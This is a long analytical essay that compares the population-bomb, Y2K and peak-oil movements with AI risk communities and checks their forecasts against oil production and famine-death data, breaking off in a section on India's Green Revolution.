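# Peak oil, Y2K and the population bomb: earlier movements built on technical forecasts of collapse, compared with AI risk communities

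## Three forecasts of collapse and the comparison with AI risk

Between the late 1960s and the early 2010s, three movements formed around forecasts that modern society was close to breaking down. One expected population growth to end in mass famine, another expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, and a third expected oil production to peak and industrial civilisation to collapse as a result. Their members argued from birth rates, software and geology, although many also had scripture in mind. More recently, some people have come to believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction, and critics often liken them to the earlier believers. The comparison needs care because the earlier forecasts turned out differently from one another and the people who believed them did not all believe the same thing.

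### The movements in outline

The population movement grew out of *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who worked mainly on butterflies, forecast famine on a vast scale and called for population control. Ehrlich gave Johnny Carson an hour-long interview on the *Tonight Show* and returned dozens of times, according to Stanford University's obituary, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). He also helped found Zero Population Growth, a campaigning organisation with tens of thousands of members by the early 1970s. Wojcik (1997), in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era*, dates the wave of influential disaster forecasts from two later books, Barry Commoner's *The Closing Circle* and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the second of which rested on a computer simulation. The movement faded gradually as birth rates fell and famine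 on the forecast scale did not arrive. Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93, decades after the movement's best years.

The Y2K movement was short-lived, and its forecast had a fixed date. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so software could read 2000 as 1900. Programmers, managers and officials spent the late 1990s on remediation (finding, repairing and testing the affected software). Scientific American's *Y2What?* estimated the cost at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. A smaller group, the preparers, doubted that the repairs would be enough. One of the best known was Ed Yourdon, a computer theorist whose book *Time Bomb 2000* was in its twelfth printing when Time's *The End Of The World As We Know It?* described his move from Manhattan to an adobe house with solar panels near Taos, New Mexico. Paloma O'Riley, a former Navy computer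 security specialist, had helped to organise more than 200 local groups through her online advice network, the Cassandra Project. Gary North, whose website Time ranked among the most popular centres of Y2K panic, told readers to buy gold and grain, quit their jobs and find a remote cabin. The arrival of 2000 caused only minor glitches, and the preparers had no later date to prepare for.

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline. The usual version of the idea comes from a curve drawn by the geologist M. King Hubbert. Peakists believed that the point was near and that the social effects would be severe. According to Schneider-Mayerson's *National Decline as the End of the World* (2013), more than 200,000 Americans adopted this belief between 2005 and 2010, a figure that counts believers rather than members of an organisation. Richard Heinberg's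 *The Party's Over* and James Howard Kunstler's *The Long Emergency* brought the argument to general readers. The movement's most influential websites were The Oil Drum and Energy Bulletin, and its most practical wing was Transition Towns, local groups that planned for life with less oil. US output grew rapidly after about 2008 as drillers used hydraulic fracturing to open new rock. In Resilience's *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (2016), John Michael Greer, who had blogged about peak oil since 2006, judged the movement dead for all practical purposes.

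AI risk communities are harder to date. They consist of researchers, forecasters, campaigners and company staff who think that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, traces the underlying idea to the 1950s and 1960s, when the computer scientist Irving John Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design more intelligent machines. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. Most of these early writers welcomed the prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, did much to turn it into a worry. In 2023 the heads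 of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The communities have no shared membership list, so any figure for their size depends on who does the counting. They also have no end date, because their central forecast is still open.

### What counts as a technical doomsday movement

A technical doomsday movement is a group of people who organise around a forecast of social collapse or mass death that rests on data, models or engineering rather than revelation. This definition excludes technical forecasts that had no movement behind them, such as the warnings of nineteenth-century writers that coal would run out and take industrial civilisation with it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that this "coal question" was common knowledge among intellectuals but left the public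 almost untouched. The definition also excludes movements without a technical forecast, such as a San Francisco group called DOOM, the Society for Secular Armageddonism. Wojcik describes its telephone hotline, which took more than ten thousand calls in about four months and played a recorded list of horrors from nuclear proliferation to rising racism. The list had no model behind it and no condition that could show it wrong.

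Survivalism is related to these movements. CenSAMM, a British research centre on apocalyptic movements, treats it less as a system of belief than as a practice of storing supplies in case of economic collapse, war or ecological disaster. Y2K gave survivalists a new reason to prepare, and many Y2K preparers lived as survivalists do, but a survivalist can stop believing one forecast and keep storing supplies.

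Secular forecasts of collapse are usually distinguished from religious ones by whether they promise redemption, but the grounds of the forecast separate them better. A measurement can count against a forecast based on a production curve or a software test, but it can count against a prophecy only if the prophet has named a day. Redemption is a less reliable test because secular forecasts vary. Believers in a religious apocalypse expect a new realm after the destruction, while Wojcik finds secular doomsday visions mostly pessimistic, with human beings or nature as the cause and nothing better to follow. Yet Wojcik also notes that most nineteenth-century secular visions promised renewal after the catastrophe, and the CDAMM entry on AI describes optimists who expect immortality and a golden age from the same technology that pessimists expect to eradicate humanity.

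Not every alarming statement by a scientist or official is part of a movement, either. Robert Bennett, the Utah senator who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether the fault would prove a bump in the road or set off a worldwide recession (quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*). An ordinary warning leaves the range of outcomes open, as Bennett's did, and addresses people who can do something about the cause. *Y2K* (Tapia, 2000) found predictions ranging from the equivalent of a bad snowstorm to an extinction-level event. Members of a doomsday movement expect an outcome at the severe end of such a range and begin to arrange their lives around it.

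In practice, people often mix technical and religious forecasts of collapse. Time reported that most of the early Y2K alarmists had reached their conclusions through religious belief. In Religion Watch (1998), Mark Andrews, founder of a group called Prep 2000, said the unfolding scenario matched the Bible's prophecy of global economic collapse and a one-world government, and that many evangelical families were already storing food. Gary North belonged to Christian Reconstructionism, which teaches that society must collapse and be rebuilt by believers on godly lines before Christ returns. He based his forecast on computer failures, but his theology gave him some hope for what would follow. According to Religion Watch (1999), the televangelist Jerry Falwell said Y2K might be "God's instrument to shake this nation". Other evangelicals rejected the alarm. In Christianity Today's *The Coming Secular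 Apocalypse* (1999), Richard Pierard, an evangelical professor at Indiana State University, called it "nonsense and hysteria to sell books".

Among peakists, the line between analysis and predictions of apocalypse was blurred. Most of them assumed that oil prices would climb steeply once production peaked. Greer describes optimists who thought high prices would force governments to conserve energy and turn to other sources, and pessimists who thought it was already too late. Both camps went to the same conferences. Some Y2K alarmists and some peakists called themselves "doomers", meaning people who expect collapse and think nobody can now prevent it, but Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, reports that many in the peak oil community disliked the word. He writes that plenty of the commentary was sober, but that the geologist Ken Deffeyes would put the words "war", "famine",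 "pestilence" and "death" on the screen during his presentations. A count of peakists therefore includes people who agreed on the shape of the oil production curve but would have disagreed about nearly everything else.

### Fulfilled, failed, postponed, averted

A forecast of collapse is fulfilled if the event occurs as stated, as when US oil output peaked around 1970, close to the date Hubbert had given in 1956. It fails if the forecast date or conditions arrive without the event. Most peakists, for example, expected oil prices to keep climbing. In Greer's account, prices swung wildly instead, because expensive oil led consumers to cut back and producers to open marginal sources. The swings came from ordinary buying and selling, not from people heeding the peakists.

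People postpone a forecast when they keep predicting the same event but move its date. Greer mocked this habit in the title of *2030 is the New 2012* (Resilience, 2014), an essay on claims that the world as we know it is about to end. In his experience, such claims reliably failed and came back the next year. Moving the date is sometimes justified, and an engineer who learns that a reserve is larger than the survey showed should do so. Postponement becomes a problem when no result could count against the event itself. *Survivalism Back in Vogue* (Our World) shows how odd that position is by describing a population bomb that "keeps ticking and fails to explode".

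A forecast is averted if people act on the warning and prevent the event. Officials who had run the Y2K repairs claimed within hours of midnight that this had happened. Meanwhile, according to Scientific American, disillusioned visitors were filling the survival websites to ask how they had been taken in.

An observer on 1 January 2000 could not settle the argument over Y2K by looking around, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs. The morning would have looked the same whether programmers had fixed a fault that would have shut down power grids or spent as much fixing one that would have garbled some invoices.

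The records that might show whether the Y2K effort was justified are poor, and the people best placed to interpret them had a stake in the answer. In *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that the effort it had urged was justified. It also admitted that the full extent of the failures would probably never be known, because neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, posted no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee was also surprised by how little disruption there was abroad.

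"Y2K" covered several forecasts that can't all be judged alike. According to the same report, analysts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the processors built into machinery, would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent, lower by a factor of two or three thousand. The difference arose because analysts had overestimated the danger from chips from the start, not because the chips had been repaired. Elsewhere, programmers were finding and fixing real faults in code, and those repairs may well have prevented other predicted failures.

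Later judgements divide along similar lines. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the spending was in retrospect unproductive or at least misdirected. Donella Meadows, who had co-written a warning of her own in *The Limits to Growth*, thought the bug "an amusing millennial panic", though she granted that the scare was plausible and that engineers close to the machinery had taken it very seriously. In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin compared the episode to *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. He wrote that programmers in large organisations remembered a huge effort that worked, while sceptics like himself remembered having been right.

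The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it unfair to score such warnings at all. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, and it would therefore be unjust to deride the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He is right about warnings that somebody heeded. But applied to every warning, his argument would excuse any failed forecast, because a disaster that never came would always count as a success. Anyone who claims that a warning averted a disaster needs evidence of who acted, what they changed, and how people fared where nobody acted.

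### Questions and evidence

The movements can be compared by asking the same four questions of each: who joined, how forecasters revised their forecasts when dates passed or new data came in, how members lived together (if they did), and what became of them and their organisations. The answer to one question does not necessarily predict the answer to another. Schneider-Mayerson found peakists who changed occupation, bought land and even left their partners, which suggests very strong conviction, yet they turned to private solutions and mostly stayed out of collective politics.

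No single kind of evidence answers all four questions.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored against outcomes | Whether the stated event happened by the stated date | Whether the warning itself changed the outcome |
| A computer simulation | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |
| A natural experiment, such as uneven Y2K repairs | How much difference the repairs made | Countries and firms differ in other ways too, and may hide faults |
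| Surveys and forum archives | Who believed, and what they say they did | People who read without posting, or who left |
| Field studies | How members talked and behaved day to day | Whether one group resembles the rest |
| Organisational records | Members, money and changes of aim | Believers who never joined |
| Retrospective writings | How forecasters explain a miss | Memory and self-interest |
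| Policy case histories | What governments did in the forecast's name | What they would have done without it |

Researchers do better when they combine several of these methods. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed groups of 1,000 and 600 people. According to a Resilience review of his later book, he also conducted interviews and took field notes at the 2009 peak oil conference in Denver. This is good evidence about who peakists were and how they lived, but not about how much oil was in the ground.

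A forecast should be judged separately from the people who believe it, but arguments about doomsday easily confuse the two. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* revives two old complaints about the scholarship. Judith Shklar argued in 1965 that historians who look for resemblances between political movements and religious sects blur real differences. Hans Blumenberg added a year later that talk of secularised religion is used to discredit modern ideas by associating them with beliefs that look irrational. The chapter proposes calling a secular thinker apocalyptic only if the thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts. By that rule North qualifies and most petroleum geologists do not, though Deffeyes, with his four horsemen, would be an awkward case. The term "technical doomsday movement" does not imply religious descent, but it can still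 be used as an insult. The temptation to use it that way is strong with AI risk, because the forecast is still unresolved and the believers are easy to observe. A survey can show that they are young, anxious or living in shared houses, but whether advanced AI is dangerous depends on the machines and on the people who build and control them.

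## Oil forecasts checked against production

Anyone can check the peak oil forecasts without knowing anything about their believers, because several forecasters named a year for the peak, and companies and governments measure oil output monthly. The result depends partly on which liquids count as oil.

### How Hubbert's curve works

Annual output of any finite resource is zero before extraction begins and zero again when it ends, and the area under the output curve equals the total ever extracted. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, drew his curves by hand within those limits. Each grid rectangle on his graph of US output stood for 25 billion barrels, so the curve for a total of 150 billion barrels had to cover six rectangles, and past production already accounted for two. He later adopted the logistic equation, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the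 rise and fall of peak oil theory*, a hostile history by an Oklahoma geophysicist.

In the logistic version, Q is all the oil extracted so far, U is the total that people will ever extract, and P is annual output:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

The constant k sets how fast output grows at the start, when Q is much smaller than U. As Q rises, the term in brackets shrinks and growth slows. Output reaches its maximum, kU/4, when half of U has been produced, and then falls at the same pace as it rose.

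Suppose the world has used 1,000 billion barrels of oil and produces 25 billion a year, or about 68 million barrels a day (mb/d). If U, the total that will ever be produced, is 2,000 billion, half is gone and production is at its peak. The growth rate k is then 0.05, because 25 = k × 1,000 × (1 − 1,000/2,000). If U is 3,000 billion, the same output gives k = 0.0375. Production then peaks when the world has used 1,500 billion barrels, at 0.0375 × 3,000/4, or 28.1 billion barrels a year, about 12 per cent above the current rate. The ratio of used to remaining oil grows at the rate k, so it takes ln 2/0.0375, or about 18 years, to double from one half to one, its value at the peak.

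| U (billion barrels) | k | Years until the peak | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) | Growth in output now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0 | 25.0 | none |
| 3,000 | 0.0375 | 18 | 28.1 | 1.25% a year |
| 4,000 | 0.033 | 33 | 33.3 | 1.7% a year |

It is hard to tell no growth from growth of 1.25 per cent a year using production figures alone, because the difference is small enough for a recession or a war to hide it for several years.

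Some forecasters tried to estimate U from the production record. Dividing the equation by Q gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U), so a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line that meets the horizontal axis at U. In 2011, Do the Math, a blog by a San Diego physicist, used this method to estimate U at about 240 billion barrels for the United States and 2,400 billion for the world. The world had already used 1,200 billion, half of that, which implied that the peak was imminent, although the blog called this a weak prediction taken by itself.

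U includes only the oil that will eventually be produced, so it depends on technique and price as well as geology. Hubbert noted in 1956 that producers recovered only about a third of the oil underground. If they learned to recover half, U would rise by 50 percent, from 2,000 to 3,000 in the example, without anyone finding a new field. A higher price also raises U, because it makes it profitable to produce from wells that would otherwise lose money. The equation has no term for technique or price, so the forecaster has to guess how both will change when estimating U.

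Peakists reasonably replied that even large errors in U move the peak by less than one might think. The extra 1,000 billion barrels in the example would last 40 years at the current rate of use but delay the peak by only 18. The arithmetic is right, but 18 years is long enough for an industry to develop a new way of drilling.

### The American peak and the shale boom

Hubbert's best estimate of total recoverable US oil was 150 billion barrels, which put the peak at about 1965. He also drew a curve for 200 billion barrels. The extra 50 billion was eight times the oil in the East Texas field, but it delayed the projected peak only until about 1970. Hubbert became famous for this later date, although it came from his higher estimate. US output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, or just over 9.6 mb/d, according to *Twin Peaks* (Tomain, 2019).

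US output then declined for 38 years, though more slowly than Hubbert had predicted. By 2000, before the shale boom, the country was producing 2.3 times as much oil as he had forecast with his symmetrical curve, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*.

In the shale boom, drillers turned wells sideways through rock too dense for oil to flow through, and fractured the rock with fluid under pressure. Deming gives the annual figures:

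| Year | US crude output (billion barrels) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 4.5 |

U.S. oil output in 2019 was more than six times what Hubbert's higher curve gave for that year. By the end of 2021, Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels in total, well above his upper estimate of 200 billion. That was also nearly all of the 240 billion that Do the Math had estimated the country would ever produce, yet output had set a record two years earlier.

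In Hubbert's defence, his 1956 totals covered only crude oil "producible by methods now in use", which did not include fracturing shale on this scale. He listed oil shales separately, at 1,000 billion barrels for the United States, but those rocks must be heated to yield oil and are not the source of the boom. The defence is weaker for his later work, because in 1967, when others were proposing much higher totals, he still held that the American total would not exceed 200 billion barrels.

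Deming goes further and argues that the method was unsound from the start, because Hubbert admitted that output could peak several times but forecast from a curve with one peak. The best evidence comes from Hubbert's own paper. Illinois oil output peaked early in the twentieth century and reached a much higher peak in 1940, after prospectors began using the seismograph to find oil under glacial deposits. A forecaster working from the first peak would have missed most of the state's oil. Hubbert used Ohio as his example of a single rise and decline, but Ohio's output exceeded its 1890s peak in 2019.

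Deming concludes that Hubbert's critics were right. In 1957 one of them, Richard Gonzalez, cited a government estimate of 300 billion barrels, which was closer to the total than Hubbert's estimate. But Hubbert forecast output over the next half-century more accurately. A government that planned around his forecast in 1960 would have prepared for a long decline that did happen.

### Dates for the world peak

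Hubbert's success in 1970 gave his method authority when others applied it to the world. In March 1998 two petroleum geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, published "The End of Cheap Oil" in Scientific American, which *peak oil 20 years later* (2018) describes as a re-examination of Hubbert's model. The article drew more interest than anything written on the subject in the previous two decades, according to the editor's introduction to Campbell's *Looking back 10 years*.

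Campbell and Laherrère distrusted the official reserve figures. Several members of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, had raised theirs steeply in the late 1980s without major discoveries, and larger reserves entitled them to larger export quotas. The two geologists dated each upward revision to the year the field was found, and on that basis discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s. They estimated that the world had used 800 billion barrels of conventional oil and could recover about 1,000 billion more. At the 1998 rate of use, the world would reach the halfway point, 900 billion barrels, in about four years. Allowing for complications such as OPEC's restraint on production, they expected decline to begin before 2010.

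| Forecaster | Year of forecast | U (billion barrels) | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert | 1956 | 1,250 | about 2000 |
| Hubbert | 1977 | 2,000 | 1995 |
| John Edwards | 1997 | 2,836 | 2020 |
| Campbell and Laherrère | 1998 | 1,800 | before 2010 |
| International Energy Agency | 1998 | 2,300 | 2014 |
| Campbell, founder of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil | 1999 | 2,000 | around 2010 |
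| Albert Bartlett | 2000 | 2,000 or 3,000 | 2004 or 2019 |
| Deffeyes | 2004 | not stated | 24 November 2005 |

Bartlett's two dates show the effect of U almost as plainly as the worked example does. But U is not the only influence on the date, since Hubbert raised his estimate of U by 750 billion barrels and still predicted an earlier peak. In a hand-drawn curve, faster growth in consumption uses up the first half of the oil sooner.

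The mainstream International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, also expected oil production to peak between 2010 and 2020. The Oil & Gas Journal article *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price* attributed the IEA's forecast to the influence of alarmists, and noted that the US government's energy statisticians expected output to keep growing.

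Deffeyes made the most exact forecast, that world production would peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. In February 2006 he announced, in *Join us as we watch the crisis unfolding* (Deffeyes, 2006), that he had been wrong by three weeks and that the peak had passed on 16 December 2005. Less than two months of later data was too little to show that a worldwide peak was permanent.

### Scoring the world forecasts

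The forecasts failed for all liquids combined. Supply stayed near 86 million barrels per day from about 2004 to 2011, which Do the Math interpreted as a plateau at the limit of capacity. By 2024 it had reached 100 million barrels per day, excluding biofuels, according to the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates*.

Production of conventional crude, which flows to the well unaided through porous rock, has been closer to what the peakists expected. Campbell and Laherrère were mainly thinking of this kind of oil. Its output had stagnated since 2005, according to a 2019 study by Germany's federal geological institute, quoted in WordDisk's *Jean Laherrere*. The IEA puts conventional crude's share of world oil production at 85 per cent in 2000 and just under 65 per cent in 2024. Total production grew by roughly a third between those years, so conventional output would have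 been about 63 mb/d in 2024, close to its 2000 level. Nearly all the growth came from tight oil (the product of the shale boom), Canadian oil sands and natural gas liquids, which companies separate from gas. Tight oil doubled from about 5 mb/d in 2015 to 10 mb/d in 2024, and more than 90 per cent of it came from the United States.

The forecasters predicted a decline, but production has stagnated. A level decade doesn't settle whether they were right, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top. With k at 0.05, output is 6 per cent below its maximum ten years after the peak and 21 per cent below it after twenty. The recent figures are also hard to interpret because OPEC members were holding back oil they could have produced. Campbell and Laherrère were wrong about some conventional oil too. They ruled out much of the deep ocean, where Brazil, Guyana and the United States have since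 raised output enough to offset losses in shallower water.

The peakists were right that old fields run down and that replacing their output takes constant effort. The IEA calculates from the records of about 15,000 oil and gas fields that conventional oil fields past their peak lose an average of 5.6 per cent of their output each year. Nearly 90 per cent of annual investment in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone to offset such declines. Shale has made the problem worse in one respect, because output from tight oil and shale gas would drop by more than 35 per cent within a year if all investment in them stopped.

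The peakists underestimated how quickly other oil could fill the gap. Campbell and Laherrère knew that unconventional deposits were enormous but expected the industry to lack the time and money to develop them fast enough. For a few years the market seemed to prove them right. In 2011 Do the Math observed that prices had tripled while output had barely moved, and reasonably asked where the new supply was. US output had already been rising since 2009. High prices had made expensive wells worth drilling, but the extra oil took time to arrive.

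Oil prices also did not make the steady climb that many peakists expected. On 20 April 2020, during the pandemic, the main US oil futures contract closed at almost −$38 a barrel because storage was so scarce. Deming calls this a stake in the heart of the theory, but one day's price during a lockdown is too little evidence for that. By spring 2022 oil cost more than $100 a barrel. Neither price is a reliable measure of how much oil is left.

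### The Iran war and the debate on peak demand

In November 2025 the oil industry was worried about a glut. *IEA sees global oil supply growth driving larger market glut* (Harvey and Lawler, 2025) reported that the IEA's figures implied supply would exceed demand by 4.09 mb/d in 2026. The Iran war began in late February 2026 and sharply reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In August the IEA called this "the largest global oil supply disruption ever", when Gulf producers were pumping 8.3 mb/d less than before the war (The National, *Iran war drives IEA to deepest cut in 2026 oil supply forecast*, 2026). North Sea crude fell from $136 a barrel in early October to about $93 by mid-November, but European diesel still cost 77 per cent more than before the war (Financial Express, *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus*,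 2026).

By then supply was recovering. It reached 105.4 mb/d in October, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). The IEA expected the average for 2026 to be 4.8 mb/d lower than in 2025, followed by a rise to 108.1 mb/d in 2027. Those figures imply about 106 mb/d for 2025, so the agency was forecasting a new record within two years of the shock. (Its monthly figures run higher than the 100 mb/d given for 2024 partly because they include biofuels.)

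A war caused this shock by keeping oil from its buyers. The fields were not exhausted, so it was not peak oil. It is still relevant to the peakists' social forecast, because world supply fell by about 4.5 per cent in a single year, and Do the Math had warned of economic upheaval if conventional oil declined by 3 per cent a year. In 2026 governments released emergency stocks and high prices forced consumers to cut back. Poorer importing countries in Asia and Africa suffered badly, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026), but industrial society did not collapse. This is only modest evidence against the peakists, who expected losses to compound year after year, with no recovery that would allow stocks to be refilled.

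Most of the argument about peak oil is now about demand. In all three of the IEA's 2024 scenarios, oil use levels off or falls before 2030. In 2025 the agency restored an older scenario based on current policies, in which use climbs to 113 million barrels a day in 2050, according to Rigzone's *IEA Backs Bullish Oil Demand Growth Scenario in Tone Shift*. It kept another scenario, based on governments' stated intentions, in which use peaks around 2030. OPEC expects growth until mid-century. Carbon Brief's *IEA* attributes the restored scenario to pressure from the Trump administration. The agency says none of its scenarios is a forecast.

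The Iran war has strengthened the case for an earlier decline in oil demand. According to the IEA, world demand fell by about 10 per cent over four years after the Iranian revolution of 1979, and growth was much slower when it resumed (Trend, *Oil demand decline in 2026 comparable to previous four largest shocks*, 2026). The stated-policies scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November, has demand levelling off near 103 mb/d by 2030. A new case, which assumes that importing countries respond to the war by switching faster to electricity, has demand falling to 97 mb/d in 2035 and 85 mb/d in 2050 (Khaleej Times, *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%*, 2026).

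A decline in production can look the same on a graph whether demand or supply caused it. Do the Math offered Pennsylvania's anthracite coal as one of the most striking fits to the logistic curve. Deming, citing earlier work on coal, points out that the anthracite never ran out and that output fell because demand fell.

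## Famine forecasts checked against harvests and deaths

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast is harder to check than a predicted date for peak oil, because records of starvation deaths are less reliable than records of oil production. But the forecast was so far off that rough estimates of those deaths are enough to judge it.

### Ehrlich's forecast and its arithmetic

Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb*, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Retro Report cites a later forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans. According to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026), he wrote the book in three weeks of evenings with his wife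 Anne, who was not credited as co-author, and it sold 3 million copies.

Ehrlich was more cautious in the chapters than on the opening page, and admitted that the scale of the famines was hard to guess. He wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come by the early 1980s at the latest if the pessimists were right. He sided with the pessimists. In the revised edition of 1971, he extended the period for the deaths from one decade to two, and added that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

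He also sketched three scenarios for the next fifteen years or so, which he called possibilities, not predictions. In one, famine in China contributes to a war in Southeast Asia, which ends after Chinese nuclear devices explode off the American west coast and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, India breaks up into starving, warring states, plague kills 65 per cent of the Egyptians, and a general nuclear war follows in 1980. Scoring these as forecasts would be unfair, since Ehrlich was sure that none would come true as written, but he did expect disasters of the same kind in what he called "the famine decades".

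His reasoning begins with compound growth. If a population grows by a fraction r each year, the number of years it takes to double is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

For small growth rates, the doubling time in years is close to 70 divided by the percentage rate. Ehrlich's example was a country with 30 births and 10 deaths a year per thousand people, which grows by 20 per thousand, or 2 per cent, and doubles in 35 years. Doubling would take 50 years if the country gained only 20 people a year for each original thousand, but it happens sooner because the added people have children too. Ehrlich put the doubling time at about 37 years for the world and at 20 to 35 years for poor countries.

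A country whose population doubles in 25 years must double its food supply in the same time just to keep people as badly fed as before. Ehrlich argued that food production in poor countries had lagged behind population growth since about 1958, and that after two bad harvests the world had 2 per cent less food per person in 1966. Only ten countries grew more than they consumed. The United States, which produced over half of the surplus, sent a quarter of its wheat crop to India that year and had no large stocks left. About 40 per cent of people in poor countries were under 15, so a very large generation was about to have children.

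Doubling food production in 37 years requires growth of 1.9 per cent a year, which is not obviously impossible. The arithmetic alone therefore could not show that farmers would fall short, and Ehrlich relied on expert opinion for that claim. Raymond Ewell, who called himself "an old India hand", could not see how India would feed another 200 million people by 1980. Louis Bean told a conference that Indian grain production, at 93 to 95 million tons, had reached its maximum for the time being. He gave odds of two to one that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

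In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, published a similar warning in *Famine 1975!*. They expected that by the mid-1970s American grain exports would not be enough to relieve hunger in poor countries. They proposed that the United States apply battlefield triage to those countries and send no food to the ones it could not save. They included India in that group.

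### Deaths from famine

The totals below add up the midpoint estimates of Our World in Data (2017), with each famine placed in the decade when it began.

| Decade | Famine deaths (millions) | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 19.2 | Wartime Europe and the Soviet Union |
| 1950s | 24.2 | China, 1959–61 |
| 1960s | 0.9 | Biafra, Nigeria |
| 1970s | 3.1 | Cambodia |
| 1980s | 1.3 | Ethiopia |
| 1990s | 4.0 | Democratic Republic of Congo |
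| 2000s | 0.3 | Darfur, Sudan |

Even the upper estimates of famine deaths in the 1970s are little more than 4 million. The forecast of "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so it was too high by a factor of nearly fifty.

Our World in Data now relies mainly on newer figures from the World Peace Foundation, a research institute, which show much the same pattern. The foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts deaths in great famines at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and at fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025), who compiled the figures, warn in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* that the methods behind the estimates vary widely and that the worst emergencies usually have the worst data. These are serious problems for comparing individual famines, such as those in Biafra and Bangladesh, but they could not hide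 200 million deaths.

A fairer test would include people who die of long-term hunger outside any famine, since Ehrlich counted them in his figures. The world death rate includes these deaths, and Ehrlich forecast that it would rise substantially. Two hundred million extra deaths over ten years, in a population of about 4 billion, would have added 5 deaths a year per thousand people. United Nations estimates show that the death rate fell over the 1970s.

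Several severe famines did occur. The deaths and causes below come from World Peace Foundation (2025), except those for the Sahel, which come from an earlier version of that list, *Historic Famines* (World Peace Foundation, 2024).

| Famine | Deaths | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Biafra, Nigeria, 1968–70 | 1,300,000 | Blockade, war, mass displacement |
| Sahel, 1969–74 | 101,000 | Drought, economic marginalisation |
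| Bangladesh, 1974 | 1,500,000 | Floods, legacy of civil war, a cut-off in US food aid |
| Henan, China, 1975 | 230,000 | Floods, failure of relief |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1,210,000 | Khmer Rouge collectivisation, enforced starvation and extermination |
| East Timor, 1975–79 | 103,000 | Indonesian counterinsurgency |

Bangladesh comes closest to what Ehrlich had in mind, because it was poor and crowded and the famine came with severe floods. But Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reports that neither food production nor the amount of food available per person dropped significantly. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that people expected the floods to cause a shortage, so they bought in panic and speculated on higher prices, which created the scarcity they feared. Others think speculators were betting that the government could no longer afford to hold prices down. On either account, people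 starved because they could not afford the food that was available.

De Waal and colleagues go further and state that population growth is not a factor in generating famine. A list of causes is weak evidence for such an absolute claim, because crowding could make a war or a flood deadlier without triggering the famine. *Famines* offers a better test by comparing population growth with an index of hunger, country by country, over 25 years. The fastest-growing countries were the hungriest at the start, but their hunger fell the most. This refutes the idea that a growing population must become hungrier, although the comparison leaves out some of the hardest cases, because Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which are hungry and growing quickly, had no index scores.

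Famine still caused more than a million deaths between 2020 and 2023, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, and the World Peace Foundation expects the continuing famine in Sudan to raise the toll for the later 2020s.

### The Green Revolution in India

Ehrlich mentioned the new varieties of wheat and rice as a hopeful sign but thought it was too early to judge them. Traditional wheat grows tall, and a lot of fertiliser makes the heads so heavy that they pull the stalks over. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, used a Japanese dwarf variety to produce short, stiff plants that could carry more grain. They were also less sensitive to day length, so farmers could grow them at many latitudes. India imported about 18,000 tonnes of this seed in 1966. The plants needed fertiliser and a reliable water supply, and they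 did best in irrigated areas such as Punjab.

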